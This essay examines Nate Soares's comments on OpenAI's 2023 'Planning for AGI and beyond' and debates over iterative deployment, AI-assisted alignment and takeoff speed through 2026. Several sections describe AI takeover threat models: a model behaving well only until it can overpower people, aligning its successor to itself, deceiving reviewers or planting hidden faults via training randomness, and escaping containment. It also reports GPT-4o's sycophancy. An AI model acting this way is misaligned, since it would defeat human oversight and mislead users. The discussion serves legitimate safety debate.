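# Nate Soares's critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023)

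## How the critique came about and what Altman changed in his draft

In February 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of how the company meant to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and deal with its dangers. By AGI he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman had invited Nate Soares to comment on a draft. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a nonprofit that had warned for years that such systems could kill everyone. A week after the statement came out, Soares published his comments alongside the draft and final wording. He welcomed much of what Altman wrote about risk but disagreed with most of the strategy.

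Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. Altman explained in a note to the statement that a nonprofit could not raise enough money once the importance of scale became clear. In November 2022 the company released the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached a million users in as little as five days, according to *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (Bove, 2023). Altman talked openly about AI's danger as well as its promise. He said that if AI goes badly, "it's lights-out for all of us", a remark Bove quoted in the headline of an earlier *Fortune* article, from January 2023.

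In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and users soon found that it could turn hostile. People in the field were waiting for GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which arrived on 14 March. Altman and Soares both assumed that AGI was something to plan for, but some observers thought all talk of it was premature. *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (Bashir, 2023), a response to Altman's statement, argued that systems like ChatGPT had fundamental limitations and that people might do better to drop the term AGI and say what they mean.

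MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research into how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. The institute changed strategy in early 2023. Its list of public work since then includes Soares's comments under March 2023, the same month Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an international ban on frontier AI development.

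In 2022 OpenAI published an earlier plan, "Our approach to alignment research". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, wrote a post to convey Yudkowsky's and Soares's "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to say what its plan was. Both men disagreed with the plan, which Bensinger summed up as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, two rival developers, to publish plans of their own. MIRI's leaders considered OpenAI's effect on the world harmful on balance, though Soares credited it with doing better than some other AGI developers. His comments on Altman's draft also credit OpenAI in some places and disagree with it in others.

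### What the statement contains

Altman begins with three principles. The first is that AGI should help humanity flourish as fully as possible. The second is that its benefits, access to it and its governance should be "widely and fairly shared". The third is that OpenAI should address risk by releasing less powerful versions of the technology and learning from them, since theory is a poor guide to practice. This policy is called continuous deployment, or iterative deployment. Altman hoped it would leave fewer one-shot problems, which people must solve on the first attempt.

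In the short term, Altman proposed to keep releasing stronger systems, with more caution as they approached AGI, and to change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. He also promised work on alignment, in which AI would first help people evaluate the output of complex models and later help them find new alignment techniques. He held that progress in safety and progress in capabilities (what the systems can do) often have to come together. He wanted the world's institutions to agree on very wide limits to the use of AI and to leave individual users a lot of freedom within them. He also hoped for a global conversation about governance, access and the distribution of benefits.

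Altman then pointed to safeguards in OpenAI's structure. Its charter had a clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the last stages of AGI development. Shareholders' returns were capped, and a nonprofit governed OpenAI and could override commercial interests. He thought that outside auditors should examine new systems before release, and that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. The copy of the statement in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* includes a note dated 28 October 2025 in which OpenAI calls this account of its structure outdated.

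In the last part, Altman wrote that he expected the first AGI to be one point on a continuum, with progress likely to continue toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could too. An AGI able to speed up its own development might cause large changes surprisingly fast. The transition from the first AGI to far more capable successors is called takeoff, and "foom" is slang for a very fast one. Altman thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and he wanted AGI developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments.

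### Soares's comments and Altman's edits

Soares's post appeared on 3 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. It also appeared on MIRI's blog and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. For each of 23 passages, Soares gave Altman's draft, his own comment and the final text, with Altman's deletions in red and additions in blue. He withheld some or all of the draft for five of the passages at Altman's request.

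Soares added what he called a "blunter follow-up" under nine passages, mostly where he thought the published text did not fully reflect his point. He had hoped his original comments would start a back-and-forth, but they had not. He guessed that his mild phrasing and many notes of agreement had made large disagreements look small. He did not expect a blunt restatement to change Altman's mind immediately, but he thought the two were more likely to converge over time if Altman understood Soares's claims, knew that he still disagreed and felt free to push back.

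The main changes of wording are below, with two passages that Altman left alone.

| Subject | Altman's draft | Published statement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of releasing weaker systems | To "avoid" a one-shot scenario | To "minimize" one-shot scenarios |
| What AGI should amplify | "human will" | "humanity" |
| Meaning of "aligned" | Models that "reliably follow their users' intentions" | No definition |
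| Safety and capabilities | The two often have to advance together | The same, plus a new sentence on the need to raise the ratio of safety progress to capability progress |
| OpenAI's earlier alignment plan | A sentence recalling "Our approach to alignment research" (text withheld) | No such sentence |
| Pace of the transition to AGI | Gradual is better than sudden | Same wording |
| Access and governance | Widely and fairly shared, like the benefits | Same wording |

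Several of these edits concern points Soares had raised. He had objected to the phrase "amplifier of human will". He had also complained that capabilities were far ahead of alignment and warned against continuing at the current "capabilities/alignment ratio", and the sentence Altman added includes the word "ratio". Soares found the promise to "significantly change our plans" too vague, and in a smaller edit, Altman specified plans "around continuous deployment".

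Altman also made changes that Soares had not suggested. He added "societal disruption" to the risks of AGI, and where the draft had said only "we" must get AGI right, he wrote "society and the developers of AGI". Soares's whole comment on that passage was "+1", forum shorthand for agreement. Altman also cut the definition of "aligned", which Soares had not mentioned, and even a sentence Soares had endorsed, which called the creation of AGI a "tremendous shared triumph".

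Some of the changes must have come from other readers or from Altman's own second thoughts. At the end of the statement, he thanks the OpenAI team and ten others for reviewing drafts: Brian Chesky, Paul Christiano, Jack Clark, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Soares, Kevin Scott, Brad Smith, Helen Toner and Allan Dafoe. McCauley and Toner sat on OpenAI's board but were not on its staff. Any of these reviewers could have asked for a sentence about the ratio of safety to capabilities. Comparing the two texts therefore shows what changed and makes Soares's influence plausible for a few edits, but it doesn't establish that he prompted any particular one.

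Soares did not claim to have caused particular edits. He complained that Altman had deleted or rephrased text to "admit more models (sometimes including mine)", without engaging with the arguments enough to move his own probabilities on the important disagreements. For example, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize", which is easier to accept for someone who expects a one-shot problem to remain, but OpenAI's policy is the same under both wordings. Altman left eight of the 23 passages unchanged. Soares had praised four of them and had doubts about the other four, which concern the gradual transition, the slower takeoff, and shared access and governance. That pattern gives his reading some support, but Altman could have revised his beliefs without revising a public document, and Soares had no conversation with him to go on.

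Soares gave the post a fair amount of sincere praise. He wrote "hooray" beside the paragraph in which Altman promises more caution than society usually applies to new technologies and says OpenAI will "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if humanity's survival were at stake. He called the charter clause "really cool" and the cap on returns "rad". He agreed with the passages on misaligned superintelligence and on AI that accelerates its own progress. He also agreed that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and later added that accidents worried him much more than misuse. (Altman's word was "forever", so this conflicts less with Yudkowsky's call for a ban than it may seem to.) Soares offered the praise partly to reinforce whatever process or author had produced the more reasonable paragraphs. In the follow-ups, he made clear that he strongly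 doubted OpenAI would live up to them.

### Replies about how the feedback was given

The post drew two comments on LessWrong and seven on the EA Forum. A notice of GPT-4's release on LessWrong, with nearly the same score, drew 149. Much of what readers wrote under Soares's post was about the exchange itself.

A LessWrong commenter asked whether Soares had requested a back-and-forth or only hoped Altman would start one. If he had only hoped, the commenter thought Altman probably never realised that Soares wanted a discussion, and that this was a likelier explanation than excessive politeness. The commenter advised asking authors questions, even simple ones such as "what do you think?", and proposing edits directly in the document, since an author can act on a suggested edit much more easily than on a comment.

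The comments support the first half of this. Soares asked for more detail in places, but he phrased none of his original comments as a question, and on the claim that a gradual transition is better, he told Altman he was "not trying to argue the point here". A busy executive could reasonably have taken that as a note for the record. The advice about suggested edits is weaker, because it would have brought Soares more wording changes like those he already had, but he wanted Altman to reconsider the strategy.

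On the EA Forum, one reader would have preferred Soares and Altman to agree, but found it "inspiring" that Altman seemed to be soliciting criticism, and wished that factory farms would consult animal charities in the same way before opening. Another found Altman's attitude frighteningly blasé and wondered whether working for a leading AI company should almost disqualify a person from the public debate on AI safety, much as oil companies should have little say in the debate on climate change. Others objected that part of the goal is to persuade the companies to act more safely, which is easier if the companies can explain their thinking, and that people accused of doing something dangerous sometimes turn out to be right, citing nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The second reader partly conceded the point but still hoped that independent voices would carry more weight than the companies.

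The acknowledgements came up again on the EA Forum after McCauley and Toner had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. One participant thought that OpenAI's safety staff had inspired much of the statement, and worried that they had since lost influence. Another, citing Soares's post, pointed out that Altman had asked for comments, Soares had given some, and nothing further had followed. This participant argued that Altman had oversold the relationship by thanking Soares, and that readers should infer only that the others named had been asked to review drafts. Another suggestion, hedged with "I could be wrong", was that Soares had felt a need to set the record straight because Altman was pretending to be on better terms with his critics than he was.

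The charge of overselling is weak. Altman thanked the ten for "reviewing drafts of this", which accurately describes what Soares did. Soares said he published because he had failed to get his disagreements across, and he did not complain about the acknowledgement. Still, a reader who took the list of names for a list of endorsements would have been badly wrong about Soares, as his post showed. Even the participants who distrusted Altman most made little of the episode. One called it "a minor thing", useful mainly as part of a larger picture of his conduct.

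## Whether releasing weaker systems first makes the arrival of AGI safer

Altman's case for continuous deployment rests on his view that theory is a poor guide to how AI will develop. In the statement that OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, he wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and that the company had failed to foresee how much scale would matter. OpenAI would therefore release a system weaker than AGI, watch how people used it and correct its faults. Meanwhile, users would learn what the system did well and badly, governments would write rules and the economy would adjust, all "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI would then release a stronger system and repeat the process. If each step was small, the world would never have to deal with a system very unlike the last one.

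Whether the steps stay small depends on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly far more capable successors follow the first AGI. Altman distinguished this from the timeline, meaning how soon the first AGI arrives. He wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and Altman thought a short timeline would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang.

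A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new AI method could use at once. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of work on AGI stopping for ten years while chips kept improving. The eventual method might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and small projects could build something dangerous. If researchers instead found the method early, AGI would need a huge and noticeable amount of hardware, and anyone who wanted to go further would have to wait for more.

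Others in the thread doubted that short timelines have this effect. One pointed out that companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computing than they did, so an AGI built soon would have plenty of room to scale up. The same commenter added that researchers working steadily for ten years would use new chips as they appeared, whereas chips would pile up unused if research stopped for ten years and AGI was then built almost immediately. Altman's reasoning therefore counts against a pause in AI research that lets chip-making continue, which is close to what Soares had in mind when he told Altman that alignment researchers would have years of work to catch up on if capabilities research halted. It gives much less reason to hurry if the alternative is slower, continuous research.

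OpenAI's conduct also fit the theory poorly. Commenters noted that the company had held back GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the field, and that Altman later sought money for AI chip manufacturing, which would add to any compute overhang.

### The one-shot problem

Soares told Altman that deploying weak systems would not help with the one-shot problems he predicted. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize", but this did not satisfy Soares, who added that no leading company was on track to acquire the other things that were needed. Soares gave little argument for this view in his comments, but he and Yudkowsky argued for it at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement.

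A passage from the supplement, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides the development of AI into Before, when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and After, when at least one could if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI Before, and the result "must then carry over to different conditions". Good behaviour Before is weak evidence that it will. A system that cannot overpower people may cooperate because it shares their aims or because it has no better option, and the two look alike from outside. Developers can first see how it behaves with a better option only After, when a mistake is final.

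Releasing weaker systems first might give people a warning. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over could try anyway if it expected stronger rivals later, and its failure would expose the fault while people could still respond. A participant in the same discussion agreed but argued that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a significantly new environment. That seems right, though a failed attempt by the weaker AI would be a good reason never to build the stronger one.

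Practice on weaker systems helps more when more of the dangerous faults show up in them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line of AI systems has 20 dangerous faults, that 90% of them show up in the weaker systems, and that developers fix every fault they see. They fix 18, and two remain in the first system whose failure can't be undone. The table varies the percentage.

| Share of faults that show early | Faults left on average | Chance that none is left |
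|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last column is calculated as if each fault had the same independent chance of showing, so the entry for 90% is 0.9 to the 20th power. Real faults may share causes. If all 20 had a single cause and appeared or stayed hidden together, the chance of having none left would be 90% instead of 12%.

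On these numbers, early releases reduce the danger, as Altman says, but they can remove most of the faults and still leave a disaster likely, as Soares says. Soares's actual claim is stronger than this. He thinks that some faults appear only when a system can overpower people, and that OpenAI would remove almost none of these faults however many weaker systems it released.

Soares also reminded Altman that releasing a system is only one way to learn about it. Researchers can study the models they already have, for instance through interpretability (working out what happens inside them). Altman's draft had said that a gradual transition would let OpenAI "learn as much as we can from our deployments", and Altman cut those words before publication.

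The usual reply to the one-shot argument is that people will get many attempts. In a later LessWrong debate, one participant compared AI with bridges, where engineers learn from each collapse. On this view, no single new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to overpower everyone else), because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly. An Anthropic researcher agreed that one model was unlikely to take over directly, but thought that a misaligned model could align its successor to itself, since companies will probably use each model to help design the next. If that happened, people could lose their last chance to correct the fault without a sudden jump in ability or a visible failure, so the one-shot problem would remain even in a slow takeoff.

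### Whether the release schedule affects the speed

Soares nevertheless expects a jump. He told Altman that some people predict a sharp change "~unrelated to your choice of continuous deployment", and that he did not expect the policy to do much to slow or smooth out a foom. The usual explanation for such a jump is AI that improves AI. One LessWrong commenter summarised Yudkowsky's argument as saying that a system that becomes expert at reprogramming itself can make big gains quickly. That could happen inside a laboratory between one product and the next, regardless of what the company had already released.

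Altman's general argument favors gradual release, but he came closer to this view in the passage on self-accelerating AI that Soares endorsed. Altman wrote there that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. Gradual release could therefore help most in the early years, while Soares worries mostly about the final stages.

Several people in the LessWrong thread rejected the premise. One, who knew Yudkowsky's arguments well, called his version of foom "grossly implausible" and saw no reason for Altman to plan around it. Another put the probability of fast takeoff at 1–5%, arguing that the brain is already near the limits of what ordinary computers can do. A critic of Altman replied that people may disagree about takeoff, but that the statement did not engage with the arguments, leaving readers unsure whether Altman took them seriously.

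A more sympathetic commenter defended the attempt to iterate. If humanity will die because it cannot learn by trial and error in the usual way, the commenter argued, it might be sensible to look for a way to make trial and error work, since working everything out from first principles is hardly easier. This is probably the best defence of Altman's policy, because it accepts the problem Soares raises. The same commenter wouldn't have been surprised if OpenAI had found its reasons after deciding what it wanted to do. Soares suspected this too, and told Altman that the policy struck him as a rationalisation for continuing the fun work of pushing capabilities forward.

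### Alexander's case for waiting between releases

Scott Alexander thought OpenAI was failing by its own standard. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that a company with a gradual policy would release one AI, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had left only months between ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and the planned GPT-4. He considered its policy gradual only in that it did not do all its research in secret and release everything at once.

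Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he reconstructed three arguments that he had heard in similar debates.

- **The race argument.** Alignment researchers learn more from advanced AIs than from primitive ones. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. They can spend that lead only once, and two extra years are worth more just before dangerous systems arrive than they are now. Until then, the careful developers should keep going at full speed.
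- **The compute argument.** People can probably cope with an AI slightly smarter than they are, which Alexander gave an IQ of 200, and may not cope with one at 1000. They want a long gap between the two. Intensive research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress has to wait for large computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If researchers leave the easy improvements unfound, the first AI could find them itself and jump ahead unnoticed.
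- **The fire-alarm argument.** At some point an AI will do something frightening enough to unite governments and companies. Faster progress now might make that happen five years before the most dangerous systems instead of five months before.

In all three arguments, OpenAI gives up time now to gain time later. Alexander illustrated the loss with the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for the arrival of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. By the new estimate, alignment researchers had eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

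Soares doubted that speeding up now would leave more time later. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up, and OpenAI's own leads in text and images lasted only a few months. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. The plan also depends on companies using a lead for safety work when they could use it to make profitable products, and on governments responding well to a crisis.

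Later events support his point about leads. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared in September 2026, it scored 53 on the intelligence index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its lighter Flash range had scored 30. Google went from well behind the leaders to level with them in about seven months, so a two-year lead saved for the dangerous period looks unrealistic.

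The compute argument held up better, since Alexander never explained why the easy improvements in algorithms would not still be available to the first capable AI. In a debate over a later OpenAI statement, a LessWrong commenter gave a partial answer, arguing that work on scaling also produces better chips, training methods and know-how, all of which help less careful developers, and that publicity makes this worse. The opposing view was that anyone who stepped aside would slow progress only slightly and leave the overhang to someone else. That is a fair point about one company acting alone, but a much weaker argument against rules that bind every company.

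An EA Forum reader was more trusting. Altman had promised to change plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, and the reader took this to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop deploying and reassess. The promise can be read that way, but it doesn't specify what would trigger a stop. Although OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, the promise was about deployment.

### A fault that release exposed

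In April 2025 OpenAI's process worked roughly as Altman had described. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday. The return took about 24 hours.

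OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI thought a combination of changes had probably caused the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It later added tests for sycophancy and decided that behaviour problems could block a release. It also concluded that "real-world use helps us spot problems" that its evaluations miss.

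This is good evidence for Altman's view, because release exposed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI fixed it within days. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, and the company overruled them because users liked it. A more cautious developer might have caught the fault without releasing the model. OpenAI also made the mistake at a large scale, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

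Sycophancy was visible in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI could withdraw the model whenever it liked. Soares is worried about a different kind of fault, in a system that people can no longer withdraw. The episode still supports him slightly, because it shows that user trials are a poor test for a model that pleases people too much, since the fault itself improves the score. A model that behaved well only while people could still correct it would pass tests for a similar reason.

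### How fast AI was improving in 2026

Until 2025 the public record looked more like Altman's gradual path than a sudden takeoff ("foom"). The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that this length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly every 210 days historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps, even though several companies had trained models at a much larger scale than GPT-4.

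In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported much the same about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the research. That month, the news site Decrypt reported that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

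The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different view in November. All of its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

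Google and METR were describing different companies, so both could be right. Google's account also shifted. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in the recent run of Gemini 4 models, though he did not claim that the process ran without people.

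The forecasters' change of mind calls for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), members of the same group, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. The November shift came mostly from one report about one company, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors. Others were also alarmed. Paul Christiano, who had reviewed Altman's draft in 2023, now thought that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up that also covers many sceptics.

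A speed-up of 1.7 times falls far short of a foom, but it has the kind of cause Soares described. It comes from AI used inside the laboratories and has little to do with when the public gets a product. Google opened Argon to selected users in September 2026, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for everyone on 13 October. The public waited only two weeks longer than the selected users, but companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them to anyone outside. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power DeepMind uses to develop the next Gemini models. By the time the public finds a model's faults, the model may have helped to build its successor. Internal use therefore takes away some of the time that Altman's plan gave society to adapt to each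 system.

Events will eventually show who was right about speed, but the one-shot problem is harder to test, because Soares and Altman would both expect a smooth record of faults found and fixed right up to the first system that could overpower people. The company Mechanize criticizes Soares and Yudkowsky's book for this in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. A milder review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Soares and Yudkowsky perhaps cannot settle. Altman's position is equally hard to test. OpenAI can count the faults that its releases have exposed, but it cannot know what share of all faults these are without also counting the hidden ones.

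## Whether early AI systems can help align later ones

Besides relying on gradual release, Altman wanted AI to do much of the safety work, though he gave this idea only a couple of sentences. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes the full plan, which has three stages. Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu six months before Altman's statement.

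OpenAI begins by training models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of a model 100 times larger that lacked this training. But the method works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. People cannot easily find every flaw in a large body of code, and a model might learn to give the answers its evaluators want to hear.

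AI therefore helps with the judging in the next stage. OpenAI had trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. In the last stage, AI does the alignment research itself, while people spend more and more of their time reviewing it. OpenAI thought a method for aligning AI of any ability was probably very hard to find, so it hoped instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people and then help align its successors.

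### Soares's objection

Soares wrote that the plan "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". His comment was about a sentence that Altman then deleted. He gave no argument, and mentioned only that he had several drafts on the subject. The reasoning has to be pieced together from what he, Yudkowsky and OpenAI wrote elsewhere:

1. The AI's research will shape the next generation of AI, so people must be able to trust it. OpenAI's side accepts this. Leike wrote that such research gives AI systems a path to try to gain power over humans.
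2. People can trust the research if the AI is aligned, or if they can reliably catch bad work. Soares does not say this in his comments, but his objection needs it.
3. Nobody knows how to make the AI aligned enough. This is the step closest to Soares's own comment. In a 2022 essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn", he argued that an AI's abilities are likely to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.
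4. People cannot reliably catch bad work. This comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that humans can't inspect a very capable system's output and tell whether the consequences will be good.

If all four are right, the plan is circular. OpenAI needs either an aligned AI or a reliable way to check AI's work before it can start, and it was counting on AI to help provide both.

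The weak point in the argument is the word "very", because the plan is circular only if an AI that does research has to be about as well aligned as a superintelligence would. Two participants in a later LessWrong debate disagreed about this. One argued that nobody can engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, and that anyone who learned to do it for a weak system would have solved most of the problem. The other wanted something much more modest, an AI that robustly does what people intend when they delegate safety research to it, without needing to share all of humanity's values. If that is enough, each generation can help align a slightly more capable one, and the plan is no more circular than using a simple machine tool to make a better one.

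Soares also doubted that OpenAI's early successes had much bearing on the problem. Altman had cited the move from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an example of increasingly aligned models. Soares replied that this approach would leave untouched a lot of important "notkilleveryoneism" work (slang for work on preventing AI from causing human extinction). Following instructions makes a chatbot more useful and less offensive, but does not solve the one-shot problem.

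### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike had answered much of this before Soares commented. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, he argued that people can usually judge work more easily than they can produce it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. If alignment research is similar, people can use an AI researcher without trusting it, because they can discard any work they can't verify.

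Leike's best evidence is from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. Chance could account for much of that agreement, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on about 63% of papers. Leike also reported 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

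But these papers were mostly not attempts to sneak a disaster past reviewers. Leike conceded that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. A malicious AI could plant a hidden fault in another model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If reviewers also can't run suspicious code for fear of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than checking it. So Leike's principle is most doubtful when an AI is trying to deceive its reviewers, which is the case that worries Soares.

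Leike argued that if alignment research were impossible to check, people couldn't solve the problem by themselves either, since a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else. This is a strong argument against the claim that alignment research can't be checked at all. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who can reply that people can check one another's work but not the work of a system that is much smarter than they are and may try to fool them.

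### How capable the AI has to be

OpenAI also thought it could avoid this circularity because an AI that does alignment research can be narrow. It has to match people at that research but could know little about biology or politics, and OpenAI expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one. Leike added that it could work without the internet, long-term memory or goals of its own. It also wouldn't have to compete in the market, so OpenAI could use expensive safety measures. Leike expected these precautions to add some safety margin for a while, but not to contain a very smart system that was trying to escape.

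MIRI's researchers think that good alignment research takes a general ability to plan, and that an AI with this ability is already dangerous. Leike thought much weaker systems would be useful. His example, hypothetical in 2022, was an AI that proves mathematical theorems. A simple program can check each proof, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is trustworthy. One LessWrong reader agreed that such a system would be safe and helpful, but pointed out that people would still have to find a promising line of research and turn it into a precise mathematical statement, which leaves them with much of the hardest work.

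OpenAI acknowledged in its own list of the plan's limitations that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", and that in this case it wouldn't get much help from them. Soares essentially claimed that OpenAI is in this situation. Both therefore agreed that this problem would make the plan fail, but Soares thought it was more likely than OpenAI did.

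The same LessWrong reader had taken up Yudkowsky and Soares's challenge to write an independent critique of the plan. The reader listed six things that must go right and judged how well OpenAI's plan and Leike's follow-up addressed each.

| What has to happen | Does OpenAI explain how? |
|---|---|
| Build an AI research assistant | Adequately |
| Use it for alignment, and slow down capabilities | Inadequately |
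| Evaluate the alignment methods it proposes | Unclear |
| Decide when a stronger assistant is safe to build | No |
| Use AI to end the period in which someone could destroy the world with it | No |
| Work out what future humanity wants, and use AI to achieve it | No |

Counting the last two against OpenAI is a little unfair, because it had set out only a plan for technical research. The fourth is a real gap, because the plan depends on moving safely from one generation to the next, and OpenAI gave no test for when to do so. A commenter under Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* similarly wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and commit to changing course if the predictions failed.

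### The ratio of safety to capabilities

Altman wrote that discussing safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two are often connected, but he thought years of alignment work could be done without advancing capabilities further. He wrote that "we die" with the current ratio of capabilities to alignment, "or even a slightly better one".

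Even the higher ratio that Altman called for in the published statement may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can overpower people once it reaches 100 points of capability, and that making it safe by then takes 100 points of alignment. Capability is now at 60 and alignment at 10. If alignment gains 0.2 points for every point of capability, it will be at 18 when capability reaches 100. If developers raise that ratio fivefold, to 1, alignment will be at 50. They need a ratio of 2.25, because alignment has 90 points to go and capability only 40. If they first let capability rise another 20 points at a ratio of 1, they will then need 3.5.

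An AI that does research helps only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities. If it doubles the speed of both, the danger arrives in half the time, with alignment no further along. If capabilities work pauses, alignment can catch up at any speed. That assumes researchers can do all the alignment work on existing models, and Altman could reply that some of it needs stronger ones.

Leike took seriously the worry that AI would speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research. Most alignment work is ordinary machine-learning work, so an AI that can do one kind of research can probably do the other. He answered that companies would automate capabilities research anyway. Once AI did both kinds of research, a company could move computing power to alignment whenever its methods fell short, which is easier than asking excited colleagues to stop their work. *Thoughts on the OpenAI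 alignment plan*, a critique on the EA Forum, called this a strange response to the concern that the tool might do more harm than good. The LessWrong reader thought that competition and profit would lead to the AI being used for capabilities research, and that every advance would be easy to justify as help for alignment. The reader put OpenAI's staff at about 100 people on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

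OpenAI's own figures later supported half of Leike's argument, that computing power moves easily from one use to another. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power given to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. That capacity went to whatever researchers wanted to do next, however, so a company that wants it to go to alignment has to direct it there deliberately.

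### The Superalignment team

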